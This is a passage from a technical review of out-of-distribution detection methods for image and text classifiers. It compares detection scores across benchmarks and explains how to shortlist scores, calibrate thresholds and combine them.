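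Zhang and colleagues also left out the shrunken versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, because visible artefacts make those images trivial to detect. The Mahalanobis distance beat the energy score by one of its largest margins on shrunken LSUN in the 2020 results.

The choice of outliers can reverse a ranking even when the network's design stays the same. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, KNN had a near-OOD AUROC of 80.8% in the first version, and softmax confidence had 69.3%. In version 1.5, KNN has 71.1% and softmax confidence has 76.0%. One of the first version's four near-OOD datasets was ImageNet-O, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a set of images that models consistently misclassify with high confidence, so softmax confidence was bound to do badly on it.

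No score is best on every benchmark in version 1.5. ASH is the best post-hoc method on ImageNet, with AUROCs of 78.17% for near-OOD and 95.74% for far-OOD data, but on CIFAR-10 it reaches only 75.27% and 78.49%, well below softmax confidence. KNN has the highest near-OOD AUROC of any post-hoc method on CIFAR-10, but a lower one than softmax confidence on ImageNet.

Changing how the classifier is trained can also help one score and hurt another. On ImageNet-200, a variant of MixUp called RegMixup raised the classifier's accuracy from 86.37% to 87.25% and the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence from 83.34% to 84.13%, but it lowered the AUROC of ASH on the same data from 82.38% to 79.38%.

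### Known objects among the unfamiliar images

A more basic fault of older ImageNet tests is that many of their OOD images contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found such objects in 59.5% of the images in Places (a set of scene photographs), 41.6% in SSB-hard and 25.6% in Textures. The benchmark counts an error when a detector correctly accepts one of these images.

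A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $c$ be the share of mislabelled images in the OOD set and $f$ the share of genuine outliers that the detector accepts. If the detector treats the mislabelled images like any other familiar ones, it accepts 95% of them, so

$$\text{measured FPR95} = (1-c)\,f + 0.95\,c$$

A perfect detector, with $f = 0$, would still have a measured FPR95 of 57% on Places, 40% on SSB-hard and 24% on Textures. It could get below these figures only by rejecting pictures that contain ImageNet objects, so the benchmark would favour a score that rejects cluttered photographs with a familiar object in the background. Mislabelled images also shrink the measured differences between detectors. Two detectors that differ by 10 points on the genuine outliers in SSB-hard would differ by only 5.8 points on the whole set.

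NINCO, the proposed remedy, contains 5,879 images from 64 classes, and its makers checked each image by hand for ImageNet objects. ImageNet-OOD, which Li and colleagues used, is also hand-curated but larger, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. Version 1.5 of OpenOOD includes NINCO but also SSB-hard and Textures, so many mislabelled images still affect its averages. Müller and Hein acknowledge this and report NINCO separately.

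### Averages over 44 ImageNet models

Müller and Hein tested 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, mostly modern designs. Judging by their names, 24 were pretrained on a larger dataset, such as ImageNet-21K or captioned web images. The table gives average FPR95. The NINCO column covers all 44 models, and the last two columns split the five-dataset results by pretraining.

| Score | Five datasets, all 44 models | NINCO only | 24 models with larger pretraining | Other 20 models |
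|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 58.9% | 45.8% | 61.0% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 58.6% | 38.5% | 70.4% |
| Largest logit | 49.0% | 55.2% | 38.9% | 61.2% |
| KNN | 48.9% | 61.5% | 41.9% | 57.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% | 53.8% | 36.0% | 50.2% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% | 34.0% | 51.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% | 35.7% | 49.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% | 28.8% | 42.3% |

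Mahalanobis++, which normalises the features first, has the lowest average in every column. On 30 of the 44 models, it did better than every other score Müller and Hein tested. The order of the other scores is less stable. KNN does better than softmax confidence on the five datasets together but worse on NINCO, where the ordinary Mahalanobis distance's lead over energy also shrinks from 10.5 points to 4.8. These changes reflect both NINCO's harder, near-OOD outliers and the removal of mislabelled images.

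Energy and softmax confidence nearly tie on average because the average combines two groups of models in which different scores usually do better. Energy is better on 22 of the 24 models with larger pretraining but on only 4 of the other 20. Compressed logits probably explain much of this difference, because networks trained on ImageNet alone usually need label smoothing and mixed images to reach high accuracy, and both compress the logits. The difference also appears within one architecture. ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet alone has an FPR95 of 90.9% with energy and 61.4% with softmax confidence. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the figures are 40.1% and 41.7%.

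On other models, output-based scores do better than feature-based ones. On the contrastively trained ResNet-50, whose feature lengths vary too much for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to work well, energy has an FPR95 of 47.3%, compared with 95.5% for Mahalanobis. The best score on that network is ASH-S, at 40.6%, but choosing by averages alone would have ruled it out, because its average over all 44 models is 90.7%, far worse than that of any score in the table.

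Even Mahalanobis++ does worse than the plain distance on three models. Two are vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the "augreg" recipe, which already keeps feature lengths regular. Normalisation raises FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3% on ViT-B16 and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the larger ViT-L16. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50, on which FPR95 rises from 49.5% to 52.0%. The augreg recipe does not always lead to this result, because normalisation slightly lowers FPR95, from 49.6% to 48.0%, on a ViT-B16 trained with the recipe on ImageNet alone.

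Pretraining can also expose a network to classes that a benchmark treats as unfamiliar. SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has probably been trained on labelled examples of many of them. The test is still realistic for a builder who downloads such a network, but the results are a poor guide to detecting classes that are also missing from the pretraining data.

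### Fifty-six versions of one network

The 56 ImageNet models that Krumpl and colleagues tested are all ResNet-50s and differ only in how they were trained. The training methods include various augmentations, contrastive learning, longer schedules, and adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The team ran 21 detectors on each model against eight OOD test sets in four categories. The near and far categories match OpenOOD's. The third category, "extreme", contains MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing, and the fourth contains synthetic images like those a failing sensor might produce.

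An analysis of variance attributed 34.22% of the variation in AUROC to the category of OOD data. The second-largest share, 21.05%, came from the interaction between model and detector.

An interaction is the part of a result that neither factor explains by itself. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 90% on one model and 80% on another, while detector B has 80% and 90%. Both detectors average 85%, and so do both models, so predicting the AUROC better than this average requires knowing both the detector and the model. In Krumpl and colleagues' data, the interaction was far larger than the separate effect of either the model or the detector.

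Leaving out the near-OOD data raised the interaction's share to 33.4%, because nearly all detectors struggle on that data and so differ less. The percentages also depend on the other datasets and models chosen. Including both MNIST digits and SSB-hard makes the OOD category matter more, and including unusual training methods gives detectors more chances to fail on particular models. The finding that pairing matters should carry over to other collections of models better than the exact figure of 21.05%.

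Krumpl and colleagues then ranked the 21 detectors on each model and averaged the ranks. SCALE came first with a mean rank of 5.15 and GRAM second with 6.54, though their 95% confidence intervals overlap. NNGuide, ASH and fDBD also placed near the top. NNGuide combines energy with nearest neighbours, and fDBD measures how far an input's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries. SCALE's mean rank is above 5, which means that several other detectors usually beat it on a given model.

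SCALE and ReAct do best, or nearly best, on the ResNet-50 with standard training, but their results vary widely on the other models. Both rely on patterns in the sizes of activations, and newer training recipes change those patterns. GRAM and fDBD lose little when the training changes. Their AUROCs averaged over the models are 1.74 and 2.17 points, respectively, below their results on the standard model.

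The study also gives reason to doubt the common belief that more accurate classifiers are better for detection. Averaged over detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.19% and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.38 below that point and −0.082 above it. Because the second correlation is close to zero, it is stronger evidence that extra accuracy stops helping than that it does much harm. Most of the models below 76.19% were also adversarially trained. This training lowers accuracy and narrows the gaps between logits, so accuracy itself may not cause the rise in AUROC.

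Softmax confidence improves greatly on the rising side, while KNN and fDBD improve only slightly. On the falling side, SCALE and ReAct get markedly worse, and GRAM hardly changes. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation, including MixUp and CutMix, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits.

Because the study used a single architecture, these differences can be attributed to training, but the detectors might rank differently on other networks. A small additional test on vision transformers supported the main findings but didn't examine in the same detail which detectors work with which models. The adjustable detectors were also tuned on validation data that included outliers, so a builder without outliers might not find equally good settings for SCALE or ReAct.

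### Why the rankings disagree

ASH ranks near the top in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, while ASH-S does very badly in Müller and Hein's. Much of the difference comes from model architecture. Only four of Müller and Hein's 44 models are ResNets, and many of the others have negative features, which disrupt the scaling factor in ASH-S.

Differences in training explain much of the remaining disagreement. Müller and Hein's ordinary ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 76.18% for OpenOOD's, so it must come from a newer recipe. On their model, the Mahalanobis distance does best of three scores, with an FPR95 of 49.5%, compared with 95.9% for energy and 99.4% for energy with ReAct. The order is reversed on OpenOOD's model, where ReAct has a far-OOD AUROC of 93.67%, energy 89.47% and the Mahalanobis distance 74.25%. The two comparisons use different measures, but the gaps are too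 large for that to be the main cause. Such a reversal is expected from Krumpl and colleagues' results, in which ReAct was among the scores that suffered most under newer recipes.

Krumpl and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis++, and Müller and Hein tested neither SCALE nor GRAM, so each comparison leaves out the other's best-performing score. Neither study shows whether GRAM or Mahalanobis++ would be better on a modern transformer.

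Readers have some reason to check GRAM's result before relying on it. Zhang and colleagues list AUROCs of 61.70% for near-OOD and 79.71% for far-OOD data with GRAM on a standard ResNet-50. Even with perfect results on the extreme and synthetic categories, its average over the four would be only 85.4%. Krumpl and colleagues report an average of about 89.7% over their models, and a higher figure for the standard ResNet-50. The two groups must have used different settings or implementations, although both worked with the OpenOOD software.

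The two studies' findings on accuracy are easier to reconcile. The most accurate of Müller and Hein's 44 models, a large transformer at 90.1%, also has the lowest FPR95, at 17.7% with Mahalanobis++. Its accuracy comes partly from size and extra data, whereas the models in the other study all had the same size and data. Better features from pretraining can help detection even if the regularisation that raises a ResNet-50's accuracy does not. Accuracy alone is still a poor guide to detection across architectures. A ViT-B16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and a ResNet-101 classify ImageNet almost equally well, at 81.8% and 81.9%, but the energy score's FPR95 is 30.7% on the first and 82.8% on the second.

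### Smaller images and another measure

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025, used smaller images and a different set of scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and CIFAR-100, used once with its ordinary labels and once with broader ones.

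They sorted the outlier datasets into near, mid and far groups by measuring distances in the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. This avoids grouping the datasets by how well the tested detectors perform on them, but it makes the groups depend on CLIP. For the CIFAR classifiers, SVHN falls in the mid group and Textures in the far group.

One of their two measures is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). The detector accepts inputs one by one, starting with the most familiar, and the curve records the share of all inputs that it has accepted although they are failures. A lower area is better. In their OOD tests, the failures are the outliers and the other inputs are correctly classified familiar images. If failures make up a share $q$ of the test inputs, the area is

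$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = q(1-q)(1-\mathrm{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

For a fixed classifier and test set, $q$ is the same for every score, so AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC. Using AUGRC therefore cannot explain why these rankings differ from earlier ones. The other measure, AURC, divides by the number of accepted inputs, so it gives more weight to outliers that score as very familiar.

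Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not pick a single winner. They looked for groups of scores that statistical tests could not distinguish from the best. For catching the classifier's own mistakes, the best groups consisted mainly of scores based on the class probabilities, including softmax confidence, on both networks. For detecting outliers, the two networks favoured different scores:

| Outliers | VGG-13, trained from scratch | Vision transformer, fine-tuned |
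|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, KPCA, ViM |
| Mid | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, KPCA |
| Far | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, KPCA, ViM |

CTM compares the direction of an input's features with that of a typical member of each class. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients. KPCA measures how poorly a compressed description of the familiar features reproduces the new input's features.

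Krumpl and colleagues list GradNorm among the weaker detectors on ResNet-50. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, which uses a ResNet-18, its near-OOD AUROC is 54.90%, little better than guessing.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference in results between the networks to neural collapse. The convolutional network's features gather closely around class means, especially on TinyImageNet, so comparing an input with those means works well. The fine-tuned transformer keeps more of the structure it learned in pretraining, and its class means summarise the features less well. This is plausible, but the two networks differ in architecture, pretraining and size, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also warn that the transformer's pretraining data may overlap with the OOD classes.

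Müller and Hein's CIFAR-100 results, from eight networks including several pretrained transformers, again favour Mahalanobis++. Its average FPR95 was 44.1%, compared with 50.9% for KNN, 51.3% for ViM, 52.5% for the ordinary distance and 62.1% for softmax confidence. They did not test GradNorm or KPCA, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not test Mahalanobis++, so neither comparison shows how Mahalanobis++ ranks against those two leading methods.

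### Text classifiers

All of these results come from photographs. For text, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, compared softmax confidence, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity to the familiar examples. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on familiar data only, adding a contrastive term to the usual classification loss. The Mahalanobis distance generally did best, and its detection was near-perfect after the most successful kind of training.

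The advantage of features over outputs therefore extends from images to text, but this version of the method requires contrastive training, so it is not post-hoc. Without that training, the advantage can be small. On CLINC's chatbot requests, Ren and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance did only about one point better than softmax confidence after ordinary fine-tuning.

It may seem odd that contrastive training helps here, since it ruined the Mahalanobis distance on Müller and Hein's ResNet-50. The usual contrastive loss ignores feature lengths, but Zhou and colleagues did best with one that uses the unscaled vectors. For a pair of inputs with features $h_i$ and $h_j$, the penalty is

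$$\begin{cases}\|h_i-h_j\|^2 & \text{if they belong to the same class}\\[2pt] \max\left(0,\ \xi-\|h_i-h_j\|^2\right) & \text{if they belong to different classes}\end{cases}$$

The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between two members of the same class in the current training batch. When $\xi = 4$, two inputs from different classes incur a penalty of 1 if their squared distance is 3, and no penalty if it is 5.

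The loss now penalises two inputs of the same class if their features point the same way but have different lengths. That should keep lengths similar within a class, which the ordinary Mahalanobis distance needs. Zhou and colleagues credit the improvement to more compact classes, which is compatible with this explanation. A builder with a contrastively trained text model therefore has to know which loss was used to train it, or compare results with and without normalising the features.

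### Medical images

In medicine, the best score function depends on whether the detector should find unfamiliar images or wrong diagnoses. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise two benchmarks that reach different conclusions for this reason.

OpenMIBOOD (Gutbrod et al., 2025) tested 24 post-hoc methods on 14 medical datasets. Many methods that work on everyday photographs failed on these datasets. Scores based on features beat those based on class probabilities in most tests, as they do in Müller and Hein's averages. ViM, which does well on photographs, was inconsistent. Changes in imaging conditions were easier to detect than new classes. Medical tasks tend to have fewer classes and less varied images, which may be why feature-based scores did better.

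Bungert and colleagues (2023) instead looked for silent failures, meaning confident wrong answers, in pictures of skin, chest X-rays, microscope images and scans of lung nodules. No advanced method consistently beat softmax confidence. The best method on average was softmax confidence computed from repeated runs of the network with randomly chosen units switched off. This agrees with the results for misclassified photographs. A hospital that wants to catch wrong answers on ordinary patients has less reason to replace softmax confidence than one that wants to notice a new scanner or an unknown disease.

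### Plankton

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from underwater pictures taken in Daya Bay, near Shenzhen. Of the 92 categories, 54 serve as familiar classes. They include organisms that operators want to monitor, such as jellyfish, which can clog a power station's cooling system. Another 26 categories, also biological, are near-OOD. The remaining 12, including bubbles, loose particles and fragments of bodies, are far-OOD. A separate far-OOD group contains images from ordinary benchmarks such as CIFAR and SVHN.

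The near-OOD organisms and the bubbles come from the same collection as the familiar classes, so a detector cannot succeed on them just by picking out a different kind of image. This makes the test closer to real camera deployment than the usual practice of testing a plankton classifier on unrelated images, such as house numbers.

ViM did best of the 22 methods, especially on far-OOD images, but the comparison did not include Mahalanobis++. This result is closer to ViM's results on photographs than to its results in medicine, which were inconsistent. Combining logits with the features' distance from the main subspace of the training features seems to suit this task.

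Han and colleagues trained nine network designs and reported each method on whichever design suited it best, so ViM's top result doesn't mean it would be the best method for any particular plankton classifier. Suppose one method has an AUROC of 95% on one network and 70% on the other eight, while another has 93% on all nine. The first would rank higher in this comparison, although the second would be better on eight of the nine networks. A monitoring station that already has a classifier would have to repeat the test on that classifier.

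## Testing a shortlist of scores and setting the threshold

Benchmark rankings are a weak guide to which score will suit a particular classifier, because a score's performance depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. A builder with a frozen model still has to test a few scores on that model and choose a threshold for the best one.

### Drawing up the shortlist

Krumpl and colleagues advise first considering how the network was trained. With standard training, the methods that rank highest on established benchmarks usually remain reliable. If training involved strong regularisation, they prefer methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, because these depend less on particular activation patterns.

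The documentation of a downloaded model may not describe its training fully. Three measurements on ID data help to fill the gap.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Change to the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of the feature vectors | Far more variation than Gaussian features would have | Add Mahalanobis++ |
| Each class's covariance against the shared one | Large deviation (0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.05 for the well-behaved ViT) | Add KNN, which assumes no Gaussian shape |
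| Largest logits of held-out images | Narrow range | Add a feature-based score and keep softmax confidence beside energy |

None of these measurements has an established cut-off, so a warning sign is a better reason to add an alternative than to drop a candidate. The exception is a network with negative features, where the justification for ASH-S and SCALE no longer holds. Softmax confidence belongs on every shortlist as a baseline because it needs no extra computation. Four or five candidates are enough, since each extra one makes it more likely that the winner came first by luck.

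### Finding stand-in outliers

The builder needs outliers to compare the candidate scores and to choose settings such as ReAct's clipping limit, but real outliers are seldom available in advance. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares three substitutes that require no extra dataset: images of Gaussian noise, in-distribution images with small adversarial changes, and classes held out from training.

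The held-out-class method removes some classes at random, retrains the network on the rest and treats the removed classes as outliers. It repeats this with several random choices and selects the settings with the best average AUROC. The builder then applies those settings to the original network. The table shows the AUROC on real test outliers after tuning with each substitute. VRA is related to ReAct and has three settings, which control how it suppresses, amplifies and clips activations.

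| Score | Familiar data | Test outliers | Noise | Adversarial changes | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRA | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 71.82% | 85.68% | 86.22% |
| ReAct | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.80% | 75.13% | 78.16% |
| KNN | ImageNet | iNaturalist | 63.79% | 86.37% | 85.99% |
| ASH | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 78.71% | 83.07% | 73.81% |

Noise is a poor basis for tuning in the first three rows, probably because many settings can separate it from photographs, so it gives little reason to prefer one. Held-out classes helped most with the scores that have several settings. Tuning on them worked nearly as well as tuning on the sets OpenOOD supplies in many cases, but not all. For PLF, which has seven settings, using held-out classes reduced the far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 95.27% to 91.90%.

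This method requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the network repeatedly. Mondal and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per experiment with convolutional networks and expect transformers to take longer. The retrained networks also differ from the one in use, so they are better for choosing settings than for predicting the error rate of the network in use.

If retraining is impossible, related public datasets are the best remaining option. For a plankton classifier, these might be images of bubbles and of other organisms from similar waters. They need to be checked by hand for classes the model was trained on, as was done for NINCO. Noise and single-colour images are still useful as a quick test for gross failures.

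### Keeping tuning and testing apart

Tuning on the outliers used for the final test inflates the result in two ways. First, it favors settings that scored well by luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 85%, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will score about 86.9% on average, although it is no better than the others.

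The settings can also adapt to one kind of outlier. Separating the tuning images from the test images does not prevent this if both come from the same dataset. Kamoi and Kobayashi's layer weights, for example, worked well on the kind of outlier used to fit them but could do worse than chance on another. A builder should therefore divide outliers by source and reserve whole datasets for the final test.

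Familiar data needs dividing as well. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, split the held-out ID data into three parts. A similar division works for a single score:

| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| ID training set | Class means, covariance and stored features |
| Held-out ID, validation part | Choosing settings and comparing scores |
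| Held-out ID, calibration part | Setting the threshold |
| Held-out ID, test part | Final measurement |
| Stand-in outliers, some sources | Choosing settings and comparing scores |
| Stand-in outliers, other sources | Final measurement |

A threshold set on the training data would be too strict. The network has already fitted those inputs, so they tend to score as more familiar than new inputs from the same source.

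### Comparing the candidates

An AUROC measured on a few hundred images is imprecise. By a standard approximation, a measured AUROC of 76% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points with 250 familiar and 250 unfamiliar images, and about ±1 point with 5,000 of each.

A paired bootstrap compares two scores on the same images, which is more precise than comparing their separate intervals because a difficult image often lowers both AUROCs. It draws images at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, computes both AUROCs on that sample and records the difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the interval includes zero, the score that is simpler or needs less compute is a reasonable choice.

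Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, propose a more conservative AUROC. They raise the measured false-alarm rates enough to be 99% sure that none is underestimated. For near-OOD data on ImageNet-200, this lowers the AUROC of softmax confidence from 83.30% to 81.85% and that of energy from 82.57% to 81.10%. The correction is about twice the gap between the two scores, but it lowers both by nearly the same amount, so it is more useful for certifying one detector than for choosing between two.

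Near-OOD and far-OOD results need separate comparisons. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested ViM and softmax confidence on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Averaged over the two groups, ViM scored 82.38% and softmax confidence 80.63%. ViM led by more than seven points on far-OOD data but trailed by almost four on near-OOD data. A builder who expects near-OOD inputs, such as unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs, would therefore pick the wrong score by relying on the average.

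Confidence intervals also account only for the uncertainty from sampling images within the chosen datasets. They don't measure how well the score would detect other kinds of outliers, so the worst result among the stand-in datasets deserves as much attention as the mean.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from the calibration part of the ID data. The obvious threshold for accepting 95% of familiar inputs is the score that 5% of the calibration inputs fall below. With few calibration inputs, this gives slightly too many false alarms on average.

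Conformal prediction, a family of methods for turning scores into statements with a guaranteed error rate, corrects this. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the rule for scores that rise with novelty. For scores that rise with familiarity, the equivalent is to sort the $n$ calibration scores from lowest to highest and set $\tau$ to the score in position

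$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding down. The detector flags an input if its score is below $\tau$.

If a new familiar input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions among their scores. The detector flags the input only if its score lands in one of the lowest $k$ positions, which has probability $k/(n+1)$, at most $\alpha$.

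With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 50 calibration inputs, $0.05 \times 51 = 2.55$, so $\tau$ is the second-lowest score and the false-alarm rate averages 2/51, or 3.9%. The uncorrected rule would flag two of the 50 calibration inputs, which puts the threshold at the third-lowest score and the average rate at 5.9%. With 500 inputs, the corrected threshold is the 25th-lowest score, and the average rate is 5.0% with the correction and 5.2% without it. With fewer than 19 inputs, $k$ is zero, and only a detector that accepts everything satisfies the guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected rule and so treats its error level as approximate.

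The guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets, but a builder has only one. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) raises this objection to earlier uses of the method. The true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets, following a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. With 500 calibration inputs, it lies between about 3% and 7% in 95% of cases, and with 10,000 it lies between 4.6% and 5.4%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol checked this by dividing about 530,000 spare SVHN images into 53 calibration sets, and the rates varied as the Beta distribution predicts.

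A stricter threshold can make the guarantee hold for the set in use. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for one that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ with a chosen probability. With 500 inputs, a builder who wants to be 90% sure of keeping the rate at or below 5% would set the threshold at the 19th-lowest score instead of the 25th.

All these statements are about familiar inputs from the same source as the calibration data, so they don't guarantee how many novel inputs the detector will catch.

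### What base rates do

Suppose a detector processes 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and its FPR95 is 35%. It wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs and catches 65 of the novel ones, so only 65 of its 560 alarms, or about 12%, are correct. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of novel inputs.

| Novel inputs in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
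|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 650 | 450 | 59% |
| 100 | 65 | 495 | 12% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 499.5 | 1.3% |

AUROC is the same in all three rows because it compares pairs of one familiar and one novel input, so it doesn't depend on how common each kind is. If the scores in this example are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC is about 92%, which can look reassuring even when seven in eight alarms are false.

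At this threshold, most alarms would be false even with a better score. A detector that caught all 100 novel inputs would still raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be right. The threshold has to change too. Setting it to accept 99.5% of familiar inputs would reduce the false alarms to about 50. With the same normal distributions, the detector would then catch 29 novel inputs, and 37% of its alarms would be right. Whether that is preferable depends on how much harm a miss would do and how many alarms people have time to check.

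The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) takes base rates into account, since precision is the share of alarms that are right. *What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends it over AUROC when outliers are rare. But AUPR reflects the base rate of the test set, which may be far from the base rate in use. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) tested with one outlier for every five familiar inputs. At that ratio, 72% of the alarms in the example would be right.

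Detection speed can matter as well. *OOD-RL-Bench* describes detectors whose scores separate normal from abnormal cases well but are slow to cross the calibrated threshold. A builder therefore has to decide in advance whether ranking, false alarms or delay matters most.

### Combining scores

Scores fail on different inputs, so using several together may help. Novello, Prudent and colleagues examined 28 scores and found that some carried complementary information while others were redundant.

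Adding raw scores rarely makes sense, because the one with the largest scale dominates the sum. A Mahalanobis distance can vary by dozens between familiar inputs while the energy varies by only a few units. The usual remedy is to standardise each score on held-out ID data:

$$z_i(x) = \frac{s_i(x) - \text{mean of } s_i}{\text{standard deviation of } s_i}$$

The builder can then combine the standardised scores by taking their average, a weighted sum or the minimum. Suppose one input has scores of −4 and 0.5, and another has −1.9 and −1.9. The average ranks the second input as slightly less familiar (−1.9 against −1.75), while the minimum ranks the first as much less familiar. The minimum suits outliers that stand out in only one respect, but one noisy score is enough to cause an alarm. If two independent scores each flag 5% of familiar inputs, flagging every input that either score flags raises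 the false alarm rate to 9.75%. Any combined score therefore needs its own calibrated threshold.

Even after standardising, one score's distribution may have a long tail and another's may have two peaks. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) replace each score with the share of familiar inputs that score no higher, which puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. They then combine the results using methods from meta-analysis.

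An average of several scores can easily perform worse than the best of them. Suppose two independent scores have normal distributions with equal spread for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the better score has an AUROC of 92.1%. The table shows how the average's AUROC depends on that of the other score.

| AUROC of the other score | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|
| 92.1% | 97.7% |
| 76.0% | 93.3% |
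| 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 24.0% | 69.1% |

In this example, the second score helps only if its own AUROC is above about 72%. Giving it a lower weight would reduce the harm when its AUROC is below that, but choosing a good weight requires knowing something about the outliers.

### TriScore: combining signals under attack

Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore mainly for adversarial shift, in which someone makes small changes to familiar images so that the classifier gets them wrong. It combines three signals: the energy after subtracting each class's average logit, an estimate of how easily a small change in the features would alter the decision, and the stability of the class probabilities when the image is flipped or cropped. It standardises the signals on at most 5,000 ID images and gives more weight to whichever looks most abnormal for the input, so the result lies between the average and the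 minimum of the three.

In a comparison with 15 existing scores on four ImageNet networks and ten kinds of attack, TriScore had the highest mean AUROC on every network. Its mean ranged from 62.11% to 72.04%, and it led the runner-up by at most about two points. Detection was still weak, because TriScore would have to flag between 71% and 89% of the unaltered images to catch 95% of the altered ones. These attacks targeted only the classifier, and TriScore did not withstand attacks designed to fool the detector too.

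The table gives the AUROC of different combinations, averaged over the networks.

| Combination | Ordinary outliers | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 80.8% | 61.0% |
| Energy and decision estimate | 81.9% | 64.0% |
| All three, equal weights | 82.9% | 61.9% |
| All three, TriScore's weights | 82.7% | 65.8% |

With equal weights, adding the stability signal worsened detection of altered images. On the ResNet-50, the decision estimate alone beat the full combination under attack. For ordinary outliers, the paper reports two different averages for the decision estimate alone, 84.50% and 76.8%, so it is unclear whether combining helped there. Seven single scores did better than TriScore on ordinary outliers, with the best at 87.12%.

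Part of the gain under attack comes from combining varied signals in general. A combination of softmax confidence, KNN and an entropy-based score called GEN averaged 66.8%, one point above TriScore. It beat TriScore only when it combined the scores' ranks, and it must store and search the training features.

### SABRE: choosing detectors on a budget

A combination of scores also needs protection against any score that tends to rate unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than the familiar ones. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) tested nine detectors on features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. With ordinary photographs as the familiar data and iNaturalist as the unfamiliar, energy had an AUROC of 98.5% and softmax confidence 87.9%. On microscope images of bowel tissue, with some tissue types as outliers, energy fell to 43.6% and softmax confidence to 29.9%, both below the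 50% expected from random ranking, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 79.6%.

SABRE uses three language-model agents to choose at most three detectors for each image. One picks the next detector, another summarises the evidence so far, and the third measures each detector's AUROC $A$ on labelled examples from the new setting. Each detector's weight is $\max(0, 2A-1)$, so a detector no better than chance gets a weight of zero. The table gives the results on the tissue images.

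| Method | Detectors run per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all nine | 9.0 | 68.6% |
| Measured weights for all nine | 9.0 | 78.7% |
| Language models choose (SABRE) | 2.6 | 76.3% |
| Detectors picked at random, measured weights | 2.3 | 76.6% |
| Strongest detector alone | 1.0 | 79.9% |

The weights account for the improvement. Choosing detectors at random worked as well as letting the language models choose, and the best single detector matched or beat every combination. With 250 familiar and 250 unfamiliar test images, most of the differences among the last four rows are within the margin of error.

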